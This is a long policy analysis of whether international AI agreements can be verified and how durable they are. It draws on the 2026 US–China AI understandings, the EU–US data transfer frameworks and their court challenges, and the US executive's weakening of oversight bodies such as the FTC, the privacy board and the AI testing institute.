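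Data centres are also hard to hide. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of 2024-era chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A foreign government could watch such a site by satellite and track its orders for electrical equipment. Belfield also describes a proposal to send mathematical puzzles to chips at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

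B could therefore probably verify a promise by A not to start training runs above a certain size without notice, at least with some cooperation from A. But Belfield's argument assumes that progress will keep requiring ever more computing power. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for it, or if companies learned to spread training across many sites. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Outside checks would then catch the most advanced models but miss cheaper ones with the capabilities that first worried governments.

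The quality of a safety evaluation is much harder for outsiders to judge. When A's institute reports that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, the model may be safe, or the testers may have lacked skill or effort. To find out which, B would need access to the model, the test questions and the people who ran the tests. A has good reasons to refuse, since the questions may contain dangerous knowledge and a visiting expert could be a spy.

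If B tested the model again after its release, it would be too late to prevent the release, but a different result could still show that A's institute had been careless or intimidated. The prospect of a retest should make A's testers more diligent. Retesting may not work, though, if the company has changed the model or its safeguards since the first test.

It also does nothing about models that a company keeps for itself, perhaps to design their successors or search for software flaws. The puzzle method would not help, because it shows only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing. B would need someone inside the company with the right to read its records, and A is far more likely to give that right to its own officials than to B's.

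Even Belfield's proposal for an international agency relies on national bodies. Under it, each country regulates its own developers, the agency monitors those national systems, and independent parties such as the national institutes do the testing. So outside checking can replace a national body fairly well for chips and large training runs, but badly for tests and internal use, which are what country A's promise to B covers.

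### The US–China understandings of 2026

China and the United States, the leading AI powers, both lack an oversight body independent of the executive that checks whether the country keeps its promises to the other. Their contacts in 2026 therefore show what shared interest can achieve almost on its own.

Fudan University traces the official AI dialogue between the United States and China to a meeting of the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a government dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. The talks planned for that September were the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They took place as part of a round of trade negotiations, as Global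 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported.

During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

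Each government published its own version. The passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new name. Though trivial, the difference shows how easily two governments can leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they settled.

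The accounts of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ more seriously. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the outcome as minimum guardrails. In the Chinese side's report, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi urged both countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, which is a proposal rather than an agreement. Neither government published a text of any guardrails.

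The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no *major* operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target. The second would let a Chinese commander order an attack and leave the drones to choose all the targets, which the first would forbid.

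These understandings hold for different reasons, and the incident channel is probably the most secure. If an AI system damaged a Chinese power grid by accident, both governments would want a quick way to establish that it was not an attack. Neither gains much by closing the channel beforehand, so it needs no inspector. It could still fail in a crisis if one side lied or chose not to answer.

The military understanding also rests on self-interest for now, because few generals want weapons that start a war on their own. In Downs's terms it may be shallow, since both armed forces would mostly do what it requires anyway. It would be tested if fully autonomous weapons proved much faster in battle than weapons that wait for a human. Each side would then have a strong reason to remove the human, and the other could not see the change, even in satellite photographs, because it would be in the software.

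The guardrails have no written text for either government to breach, but the two governments expect to keep meeting. Their next summit was due in mid-December, at the G20 in Miami, and each still wants things from the other on trade. This is roughly Keohane's diffuse reciprocity, and it has already withstood some strain. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, but the meeting went ahead.

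It would be a mistake to read much more into that, because Trump spoke against global regulation of AI on the same day he met Xi (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Before the September summit, Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). So far the two governments have kept within those limits by promising very little. Their contacts in 2026 support two points that Ho and colleagues made in 2023, that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult and that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers.

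### When a new government wants something else

The main objection is that an election can suddenly change what a government sees as its country's interests. The case for independent bodies is based on that problem, and a theory that relies on continuing interest seems to assume the problem won't arise.

The Iran nuclear deal, which took effect in 2016, failed because a new American president did not want it, even though outside checking had worked well. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme and gave international inspectors extensive access in return for relief from sanctions. The inspectors reported that Iran was complying. Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the deal did too little about Iran's programme, its missiles and its role in the region. Iran kept to the terms for a while and then began to abandon them.

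However, an independent body might not have saved the deal. The inspectors were already independent of the American executive, and no national regulator could have stopped a president from restoring sanctions that he had the power to lift or impose. Independence protects the checking from interference, so it helps only when a hostile executive would rather corrupt the checking than openly leave the agreement.

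Defenders of the shared-interest view can also point to agreements that survived much larger political changes. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the first START treaty in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The treaty still took effect in 1994 and ran its full fifteen years, under three American presidents. Leaders who disagreed about much else wanted to know how many missiles the other side had. If governments come to fear an AI-assisted epidemic the way they feared those missiles, their promises to test AI systems for that risk may also outlast elections.

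When interests change, outside checking at least gives the other parties a warning. They can reduce their cooperation, build defences or renegotiate without having to trust anyone in the country whose interests changed. For B, this may be more useful than a court case in A that ends two years later.

This reply is convincing for promises about chips and training runs, where a change of policy would show up in purchases and power use, but it is much weaker for the promise about testing. If a new president told A's institute to test a favoured company less strictly, the data centres would use as much power as before and the reports would still arrive on time.

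## Does an agreement end when its oversight body loses independence? The record of EU–US data transfers

Country B would then have to decide whether to keep relying on those reports. The European Union has faced a similar decision since March 2025, when President Trump dismissed two members of the FTC, which polices how American companies treat Europeans' personal data. So far the EU has kept relying on the FTC.

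The EU's data arrangements with the United States are the closest precedent for an AI agreement that depends on national oversight. Data may flow freely to the United States only while American protection of it matches the EU's. The EU cannot inspect American companies or intelligence agencies itself, so it relies on American institutions to check them, much as B relies on A's testing institute.

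Although they are usually called agreements, the three EU–US data transfer arrangements are legally adequacy decisions, which the European Commission adopted based on American promises. The Commission can therefore repeal one without American consent, and the EU's courts can annul it.

### Safe Harbor, 2000–2015

The European Commission adopted Safe Harbor, the first EU–US data transfer framework, on 26 July 2000. American companies joined by sending the Department of Commerce a letter promising to follow a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had joined, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple.

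In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies were collecting data from internet companies on a huge scale. The Commission reviewed Safe Harbor and reported that November that a significant number of members did not fully comply with its principles. Every company involved in PRISM, one of the surveillance programmes, appeared to be a member. The Commission concluded that "the current implementation of Safe Harbour cannot be maintained". But it thought revoking Safe Harbor would hurt companies on both sides of the Atlantic, so it left the arrangement in force and opened talks with the US government.

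Safe Harbor ended because of a complaint by one Facebook user, Max Schrems, who later founded noyb. In June 2013 he asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused, partly because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate in its Safe Harbor decision. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. On 6 October 2015 the CJEU declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid.

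The CJEU's *Schrems* (2015) set the standard for every later framework. A foreign country may use different methods from the EU's, but its data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and effective in practice. The Commission must recheck its finding of adequacy periodically, and whenever evidence casts doubt on it. The CJEU also held that a court reviewing an adequacy decision must take account of what has happened since the Commission adopted it. A framework that was lawful at first could therefore become unlawful if a president later disabled the oversight it relied on.

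Safe Harbor failed because American national security requirements overrode its privacy principles without limit, and the Commission had made no finding that American law restrained surveillance or gave Europeans a remedy against it, not because an oversight body had lost its independence. The FTC could not restrain surveillance or provide a remedy because its powers covered commercial disputes, not the conduct of the state. The CJEU did not question the FTC's independence, and *Humphrey's Executor* still protected its members from removal without cause at the time. The judges defended the independence only of European oversight bodies, because the Safe Harbor decision had restricted national regulators' power to act on complaints such as Schrems's.

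### Privacy Shield, 2016–2020

The second framework, Privacy Shield, took effect in July 2016. It kept voluntary membership and added an Ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Schrems had continued his case against Facebook, and on 16 July 2020 the court struck down this framework too.

The first problem was again surveillance law. In *Schrems II* (Case C-311/18, 2020), the CJEU found that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act set no limits on agencies' power to collect foreigners' communications for foreign intelligence purposes. A special American court approved whole programmes once a year but did not check whether the agencies had chosen individual targets properly. A presidential directive imposed some restraints, but the US government conceded that Europeans could not enforce them in court.

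The second problem was the Ombudsperson, a State Department official who was appointed by the secretary of state and reported directly to the secretary. The CJEU found no indication in the Commission's decision of any particular guarantee against dismissal, and held that this undermined the Ombudsperson's independence from the executive. It also found no power to bind the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation the Ombudsperson found, but Europeans could not legally enforce that promise.

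The judges reached this conclusion because the rules on the Ombudsperson's appointment, removal and powers were too weak, and they did not find that anyone had interfered with the Ombudsperson. The British and American AI testing institutes would almost certainly not meet the same standard, since each sits inside a department that can dismiss its head, but no AI agreement requires them to meet it.

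### Why the first two collapses prove less than they seem to

The record only partly supports the idea that these frameworks end when American oversight loses its independence. The court annulled the second framework in 2020 partly because US oversight bodies were insufficiently independent. Dvoretzky and colleagues also cite this as a partial reason for the 2015 annulment of the first, but the complaint then was that the FTC had no authority over the intelligence agencies, and making the FTC more independent would not have given it that authority.

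In both cases the court acted on flaws in the original design, not because a president had attacked an oversight body. The Safe Harbor documents included the national security exception from the start, and the Ombudsperson was always part of the State Department. The two judgments are good evidence that a foreign court will end an arrangement whose oversight was badly designed. A president turning against a body that foreigners had accepted as independent is a different problem, which has arisen only under the third framework.

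### The Data Privacy Framework under a hostile president

The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023, against the non-binding advice of the European Parliament. The framework's main addition was the Data Protection Review Court, whose judges have the removal protection and binding powers that the Ombudsperson lacked. The FTC remained responsible for overseeing companies, and the Commission described it as independent, citing its members' for-cause removal protection.

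Within two months of returning to office in January 2025, Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners and three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a role in choosing the review court's judges. Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* quoted Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, as writing that ending the independence of both bodies "likely dooms" the adequacy decision. His prediction was reasonable because the European Commission had named both bodies as safeguards. Twenty months later, after *Trump v. Slaughter* had also removed the legal protection for the FTC's independence, the framework was still in force.

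### The Latombe judgment

The first legal test came from Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the CJEU, dismissed his case. Caitlin Fennessy of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told The Record that this was the first time one of the EU's high courts had upheld a data transfer framework on its merits (*European Court rejects challenge to EU-US data transfer agreement*).

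Latombe argued that the review court could not be impartial, because the attorney general appoints its judges after consulting the oversight board, which is part of the executive. According to Nash, the General Court answered that the board's membership must be bipartisan and may not include serving members of the government. But by the time of the judgment, the board had lost its Democratic members.

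Latombe's other main objection was that American agencies could collect data in transit from Europe in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court held that the 2020 judgment required only judicial review afterwards, which the review court could provide. He also complained that American law has no general ban on decisions made entirely by computer. The General Court replied that EU law still covered many of these decisions, and that American laws on credit, jobs, housing and insurance covered most of the rest.

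The answer about the oversight board was out of date because the General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023. The court confirmed only that protection was adequate "on the date of adoption", according to its summary, which Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC) reprinted in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025). Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, criticised this approach as a departure from the CJEU's practice of considering later events.

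Nash attributes it to the type of case. Latombe asked the General Court directly to annul the decision, and in such actions the judges ask whether a measure was lawful when the institution adopted it. Schrems's cases reached the CJEU as questions from an Irish court. In the first of them, the judges examined the validity of the decision at issue on their own initiative and held that events after its adoption counted. Nash's explanation seems the better one. Either way, in the only European judgment on the framework since Trump's return, the judges did not consider anything he had done.

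The General Court left that question to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, the Court pointed out that the Commission may amend or repeal the decision at any time if American data protection weakens.

### The Commission's response to *Slaughter*

A US Supreme Court ruling on 29 June 2026 gave the European Commission a reason to reassess the EU–US data transfer agreement. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "taken note" of the ruling and would carefully analyse its implications.

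The next day Schrems repeated his call for an orderly repeal in a letter to the Commission. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026) asked for transition periods, so that companies would not lose their legal basis overnight as they had in 2015 and 2020. Schrems argued that the conflict between the EU treaties and the US Constitution would outlast the Trump administration. He acknowledged that the adequacy decision would stay in force until it was repealed or annulled. On 9 July TACD (2026), a coalition of American and European consumer groups, asked the Commission to revoke the adequacy decision if it found American oversight insufficiently independent.

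The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, intervened at the end of July. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), reminded the Commission that independent supervision is a key element of adequacy and pointed out that the 2023 decision expressly relied on the removal protection the Supreme Court had just struck down. She asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the framework, but did not ask for any suspension.

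The letter was mild, but it came from the officials who would have to handle Europeans' complaints. While an adequacy decision stands, national regulators have few other options. They cannot block transfers on the ground that American protection is inadequate, but they can investigate a complaint and take their doubts to a national court, which may refer the question to the CJEU.

BBB National Programs, which has a commercial stake in the framework because it sells certification and dispute-resolution services to participating companies, argued in *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* that a fresh assessment could provide firmer evidence for the framework. The argument is sound, but only if the Commission completes the assessment and publishes the result.

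As of 19 November 2026, the assessment was still "ongoing", according to Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that Klingvall expected no consequences for the framework. Her American counterpart, Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department, also saw no "practical impact" from the ruling.

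Klingvall stressed that *Slaughter* mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Government access was the reason the CJEU struck down both earlier frameworks. But in *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Max Noll cites a 2010 case in which the CJEU held that Germany's regulators had to be independent of government even when they supervised only private companies. He argues that a foreign regulator has to meet a comparable standard, and that the FTC no longer can if a president may dismiss its members at will. The CJEU has not decided how closely a foreign regulator must match a European one, and the "essentially equivalent" standard leaves some room for difference.

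Noll suggests that a president could solve the problem with an executive order protecting the independence of the FTC, or at least of its staff who deal with European data. But a president could revoke that order as easily as the one behind the review court. An administration that sees no practical problem also has little reason to sign it.

Klingvall also said that the ruling does not affect the other legal tools for sending data abroad. The most common are standard contractual clauses, a text approved by the Commission in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers were less sure, because a company that uses the clauses must assess the law of the receiving country, and companies have generally assumed in these assessments that the FTC is independent.

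### How the three frameworks score

The table applies the three senses of durability to each framework.

| Framework | Formal survival | Working oversight | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 15 years, until the CJEU struck it down in October 2015 | The FTC could act against companies, but many broke the rules; no remedy against surveillance | Continued to the end, despite the Commission's own criticisms in 2013 |
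| Privacy Shield | 4 years, until the CJEU struck it down in July 2020 | The FTC as before; an Ombudsperson without removal protection or binding powers | Continued to the end |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023; still in force in November 2026 | The FTC keeps its powers but not its independence; the review court's decisions are secret | Growing, with more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 |

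The third framework has formally held up well through almost two years of executive hostility. But it has not yet lasted as long as Privacy Shield did, and will not until July 2027.

Whether oversight works is harder to score. The FTC can still investigate and sue companies, and nobody has shown that it has let a company go unpunished for mistreating Europeans' data. A fair score for the FTC might be "working, but no longer independent". Outsiders cannot tell whether the review court is working well or hardly at all.

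Reliance on the framework has grown. Allioui counted more than 2,800 certified companies in October 2025, and Duball's figure for November 2026 is about a third higher. However, companies join because membership makes their transfers legal, whatever they think of the FTC. Most also do not trust the framework to last. In 2025 the Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch noted that most had also signed standard contractual clauses, in some cases on terms that take effect only if the framework falls.

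In all three cases, companies relied on the framework for as long as it was legally valid, largely regardless of the state of its oversight. They used Safe Harbor for almost two years after the Commission listed its failings, and had to stop when the CJEU invalidated it.

### Do the safeguards work, or does nobody want to look?

Officials on both sides say the framework has survived because its safeguards still work. Greenstein points out that the FTC's commissioners must still enforce the law and that the agency's existing settlements with companies remain in place. Few disputes need the FTC, because a European with a complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent dispute-resolution service, and can finally demand binding arbitration. Greenstein says a case reaches the FTC only after a company has committed fairly serious misconduct.

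Dvoretzky and colleagues mention state attorneys general as another safeguard. These officials enforce state privacy and consumer protection laws, do not answer to the president, and might become more active if the FTC became lax. This is a strength of the American system that the debate in Brussels has mostly overlooked. But state attorneys general have no duty to enforce the framework for Europeans, and many states have no comprehensive privacy law.

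Greenstein also does not address the critics' main objection. They accept that the FTC still has its powers, but doubt that it would use them against a company the president wanted to protect, and a president is most likely to take an interest in the serious cases. Europeans would not hear about an investigation that the commissioners decided not to open. Greenstein works for the executive whose influence is in question.

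Alternatively, both sides may gain too much from the framework to examine it closely. Noll notes that almost every economic activity now involves exchanging personal data, so an interruption could do damage that is hard to foresee. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers thought repeal unlikely "in the current geopolitical context". The American government also has an interest and is a party to Latombe's case alongside the Commission and Ireland.

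The Commission's response to Safe Harbor's flaws is the best evidence for this explanation. In 2013 it concluded in writing that Safe Harbor could not be maintained in its current form, yet it kept the framework in place, while trying to negotiate improvements, until a court intervened. Since the Commission did not repeal a framework whose safeguards it had found inadequate, its failure to repeal the present one is very little evidence that the present safeguards work.

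The Commission's delay since *Slaughter* is also weak evidence that it does not want to reach an awkward conclusion. Nearly five months after the ruling, its official was still describing an ongoing assessment. If the Commission were confident that American oversight was still adequate, it could publish its reasons and strengthen the framework before the next lawsuit. However, the delay may only reflect how slowly large bureaucracies work.

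Both explanations may be partly right. Most companies may be treating European data decently, for commercial reasons or because they fear a state attorney general, and the Commission may also prefer not to ask what the FTC would do in a hard case. On present evidence, though, the shared gains explain the framework's survival better than the safeguards do.

This complicates the earlier illustration, in which a government keeps its promise if future cooperation is worth more than the gain from cheating. When cooperation is valuable, Washington has a reason to keep its promise, but the EU is also reluctant to punish a breach, because withdrawing cooperation would hurt its own companies. A president who knows this has less to lose by cheating.

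### What the pending appeal would settle

Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025, and the court had still not ruled in November 2026. His four grounds of appeal, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), show how much the judges are likely to decide.

He argues first that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent. Second, he argues that a tribunal must be "previously established by law" and that an executive order cannot meet this requirement. His third and fourth arguments are that agencies need no prior approval to collect data in bulk and that the president can secretly add to the purposes for which they may do so.

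None of these grounds concerns the FTC. If the CJEU also considers only the situation in July 2023, it could uphold the framework without addressing *Slaughter* or the dismissals. Or it could annul the framework for faults present from the start, as it did with the two earlier frameworks. All three would then have fallen for much the same reason, and it would still be unclear whether executive hostility is enough to end such a framework.

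The second ground matters most for AI agreements. The General Court judged the review court by its safeguards, not its legal form. If the CJEU agrees, an American president could offer Europe an AI oversight body created by executive order, and the EU would have some legal basis for accepting it. If the CJEU disagrees, a statute would have to create the body, and *Slaughter* has made it very difficult for Congress to create a powerful regulator that is also independent. Noll's proposed fix for the FTC would probably fail as well.

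There are reasons to expect the CJEU to be tougher on the framework than the General Court was. Allioui observes that the General Court relied mainly on a European Court of Human Rights judgment that gives governments some latitude over intelligence work, and set aside the CJEU's own stricter rulings on surveillance. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* describes the CJEU as historically more sceptical.

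The CJEU might also never reach these questions. Someone who asks the EU's courts directly to annul a decision normally has to show that it concerns him directly and individually, and the Commission argued that Latombe could not. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that the General Court did not decide this point because it was rejecting his arguments anyway. Joe Jones, in a discussion published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, doubted that the CJEU would dismiss such an important case on that ground.

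A legal challenge from noyb would be directly about the FTC. In the summer noyb said it would go to court within weeks if the Commission did not act, according to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt*. In August Schrems said his lawyers were drafting the case, but by mid-November they had not filed it. The treaties allow two months for a direct action, which ran out in 2023, so noyb will probably have to start with a national regulator or court, as Schrems did before. This route is slower, but it lets the judges consider what has happened since 2023.

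Schrems's first complaint took 27 months to produce a judgment. At that pace, a complaint filed in December 2026 would lead to a ruling in March 2029, about two months after Trump's term ends. Even if a European court found that the FTC had lost its independence, the ruling could therefore come after the president who dismissed its members had left office.

### AI agreements without a Schrems

This route is slow, but it has ended two frameworks that the Commission was willing to keep. Most AI agreements have nothing like it. The Framework Convention on AI leaves disputes to negotiation between governments, and the testing memoranda and the Paris Call have no dispute procedure. If a Canadian nurse suspected that an American testing institute had been too lenient in testing a model her hospital uses, she could not file a complaint under any of these instruments. Her government would decide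 whether to keep accepting the institute's reports, and it would have the same reasons as the Commission not to examine the institute's work too closely.

Even if a court could hear a challenge, it would be hard to find someone entitled to bring one. Schrems could complain about his own data because EU law gives every individual a right to data protection. A model that makes biological weapons easier to build endangers everyone, so no one person has an obvious claim. The most likely challenger may be a commercial rival. If the EU adopted a binding decision to accept American test results, EU courts could review that decision, and a European developer that still had to pass stricter tests at home would have a grievance and the money to pursue it.

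B's ministers would also put off ending an AI agreement for as long as they could, because they would have no substitute for it. When the CJEU struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, companies could still transfer data under standard contractual clauses, at some cost and with some legal risk. If B stopped accepting A's test reports, it would have to test the models itself, probably with less access, or take them out of its hospitals and banks.

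An AI agreement could therefore formally remain in force longer than any of the data frameworks while having less effect. Safe Harbor remained in force between November 2013 and October 2015 although the Commission had said it could not continue unchanged. An AI agreement could remain in force despite similar doubts for decades, because no court would be considering whether to strike it down.

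## Can a government disable an oversight body without abolishing it?

An American president can disable an oversight body without abolishing it. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has dismissed board members, replaced leaders, rewritten a mission and reportedly halted publication at bodies that still formally exist. A foreign partner that relies on such a body can notice some of these methods much more easily than others.

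### Dismissing enough members to lose a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats and needs three members for many of its statutory tasks. One seat was already empty when Trump returned to office. In late January 2025 he dismissed the three Democrats, which left a single Republican, too few for those tasks. The government argued that a president may remove the board's members without cause, and it did not accuse the three of neglect or misconduct.

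The board's staff stayed on and could still publish in their own name, as they did that September with their report on surveillance safeguards. However, a staff report lacks the authority of findings that a bipartisan board has voted on.

Congress had already tried once to free this board from the White House. It created the board in 2004 within the Executive Office of the President, and members served "at the pleasure of the President". In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report and deleted a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials considered problematic. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits and told Congress that "it simply was not possible to have independent oversight" on those terms. That August, Congress moved the board out of the Executive Office, gave its members six-year terms and allowed no more than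 three from the same party. It also removed the "pleasure of the President" clause, but did not add a rule against removal without cause.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February 2025, and the case depended largely on the statute's lack of an express limit on removal. On 21 May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the dismissals were unlawful. The court conceded the omission but found that the board's structure and function clearly imply a limit. The board could hardly judge the executive's conduct if the executive could dismiss its members at will.

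The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, suspended the ruling on 1 July. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) reasons that Congress must use very clear language to restrict a president's removal power. Courts have occasionally inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases, whereas this board analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that their removal would leave the board without a quorum and unable to do its job. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments in *Trump v. Wilcox* and had still kept the dismissed officials out. The board could therefore stay disabled throughout the litigation.

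In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit put the appeal over Trump's privacy-board firings on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, but the dispute continued. In mid-November James was still urging the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). The same court was also considering what *Slaughter* means for Trump's removals at two small boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

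The FTC's statute expressly protected its members, but the Supreme Court struck the protection down because the commission exercised so much power over private companies. The privacy board has a better constitutional argument than the FTC had because it has hardly any power over anyone, and must ask the attorney general even to issue a subpoena. But its statute doesn't expressly protect its members, so they must first persuade the court that Congress protected them at all.

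### What Europe had been told about the board

European officials believed that the board's members had this protection, and American officials had encouraged that belief. The legal scholar Peter Swire, a defender of the Data Protection Review Court, collected the evidence for the appeals court in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). He reported finding no official American statement before 2025 that denied the board's independence. In 2016, the top lawyer for the US intelligence director wrote to the EU that the board was an independent agency and "sets its own agenda". Swire argues that it obviously could not do so if a president could dismiss its members.

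The European Commission cited the board's independence when it adopted the Data Privacy Framework in 2023. The EU's General Court also cited it in September 2025, just over seven months after the dismissals.

Swire supported LeBlanc and Felten, and his examples show what American officials told Europe rather than what Congress enacted. They are still good evidence that Europe had relied for about a decade on a protection that the statute never spelled out. Europe's lawyers could have found the gap by reading the statute, but the board's conduct gave them no reason to look. In 2024, for example, a majority of the board wanted to require a court order before officials searched a surveillance database for Americans' communications. The Biden administration strongly opposed this, and the proposal failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote.

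The dismissals were public within days, so the EU did not need an inspector to discover them. It noticed and kept the framework anyway.

### Ending every membership in one memo

The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members on the first day of Trump's second term. President Biden had ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate serious computer intrusions, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its members came from government agencies and private companies. In 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft, whose avoidable security failures had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

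On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. He wrote in a memo that he was doing so to eliminate the misuse of resources and make sure the department's activities put national security first. He invited former members to reapply and left Biden's order in place.

The memo covered every committee, so it is weak evidence that the administration objected to this board in particular. But the national security reason fits the board poorly, because the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that had penetrated American telephone companies.

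Members of the US Cyber Safety Review Board had no protection against removal, and the Department of Homeland Security could choose when, or whether, to replace them. Foreign governments learned of the memo dismissing the members almost at once, but they could not find out what the board's Salt Typhoon investigation would have found, even though the same hackers had targeted networks in other countries.

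### New names, a new mission and two lost directors

The American AI testing institute has kept its staff and its place in the Commerce Department, but it no longer has the role that foreign partners agreed to work with. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to SSTI's summary of the announcement, the new centre is industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

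The centre has since changed its name again, to suit Trump's preferred term for AI. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes its present mission on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre still evaluates serious dangers, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

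This last task would trouble country B, whose ministers want the centre's reports to decide how strictly to regulate American models. The centre now also has to argue that B should regulate those models less, so B has a new reason to doubt reassuring test results, even if they are honest.

Lutnick took away some of the institute's freedom from direction, although it had little to begin with. He could do this by announcement because no statute fixed the institute's purpose. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2024 would have given it a legal basis, but the bill expired at the end of that Congress, and there is no sign that a later Congress has provided one. Foreign partners could read the new mission on a public website.

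The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government hired the AI researcher Collin Burns as director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason for his departure.

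According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over the job temporarily. Raman had only just arrived from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation on 6 July. In November he was still acting head of CAISI while also running NIST.

Burns's dismissal is a plain example of removal at will. Fall's case is less clear, because an official may resign under pressure or want another job. Either way, a foreign institute trying to agree on a testing plan with its American counterpart would have dealt with at least three directors in four months. Observers abroad can easily see this turnover, but would find it hard to tell whether it was deliberate or bad luck in hiring.

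### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre as national security concerns grew. The centre had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of the most advanced models.

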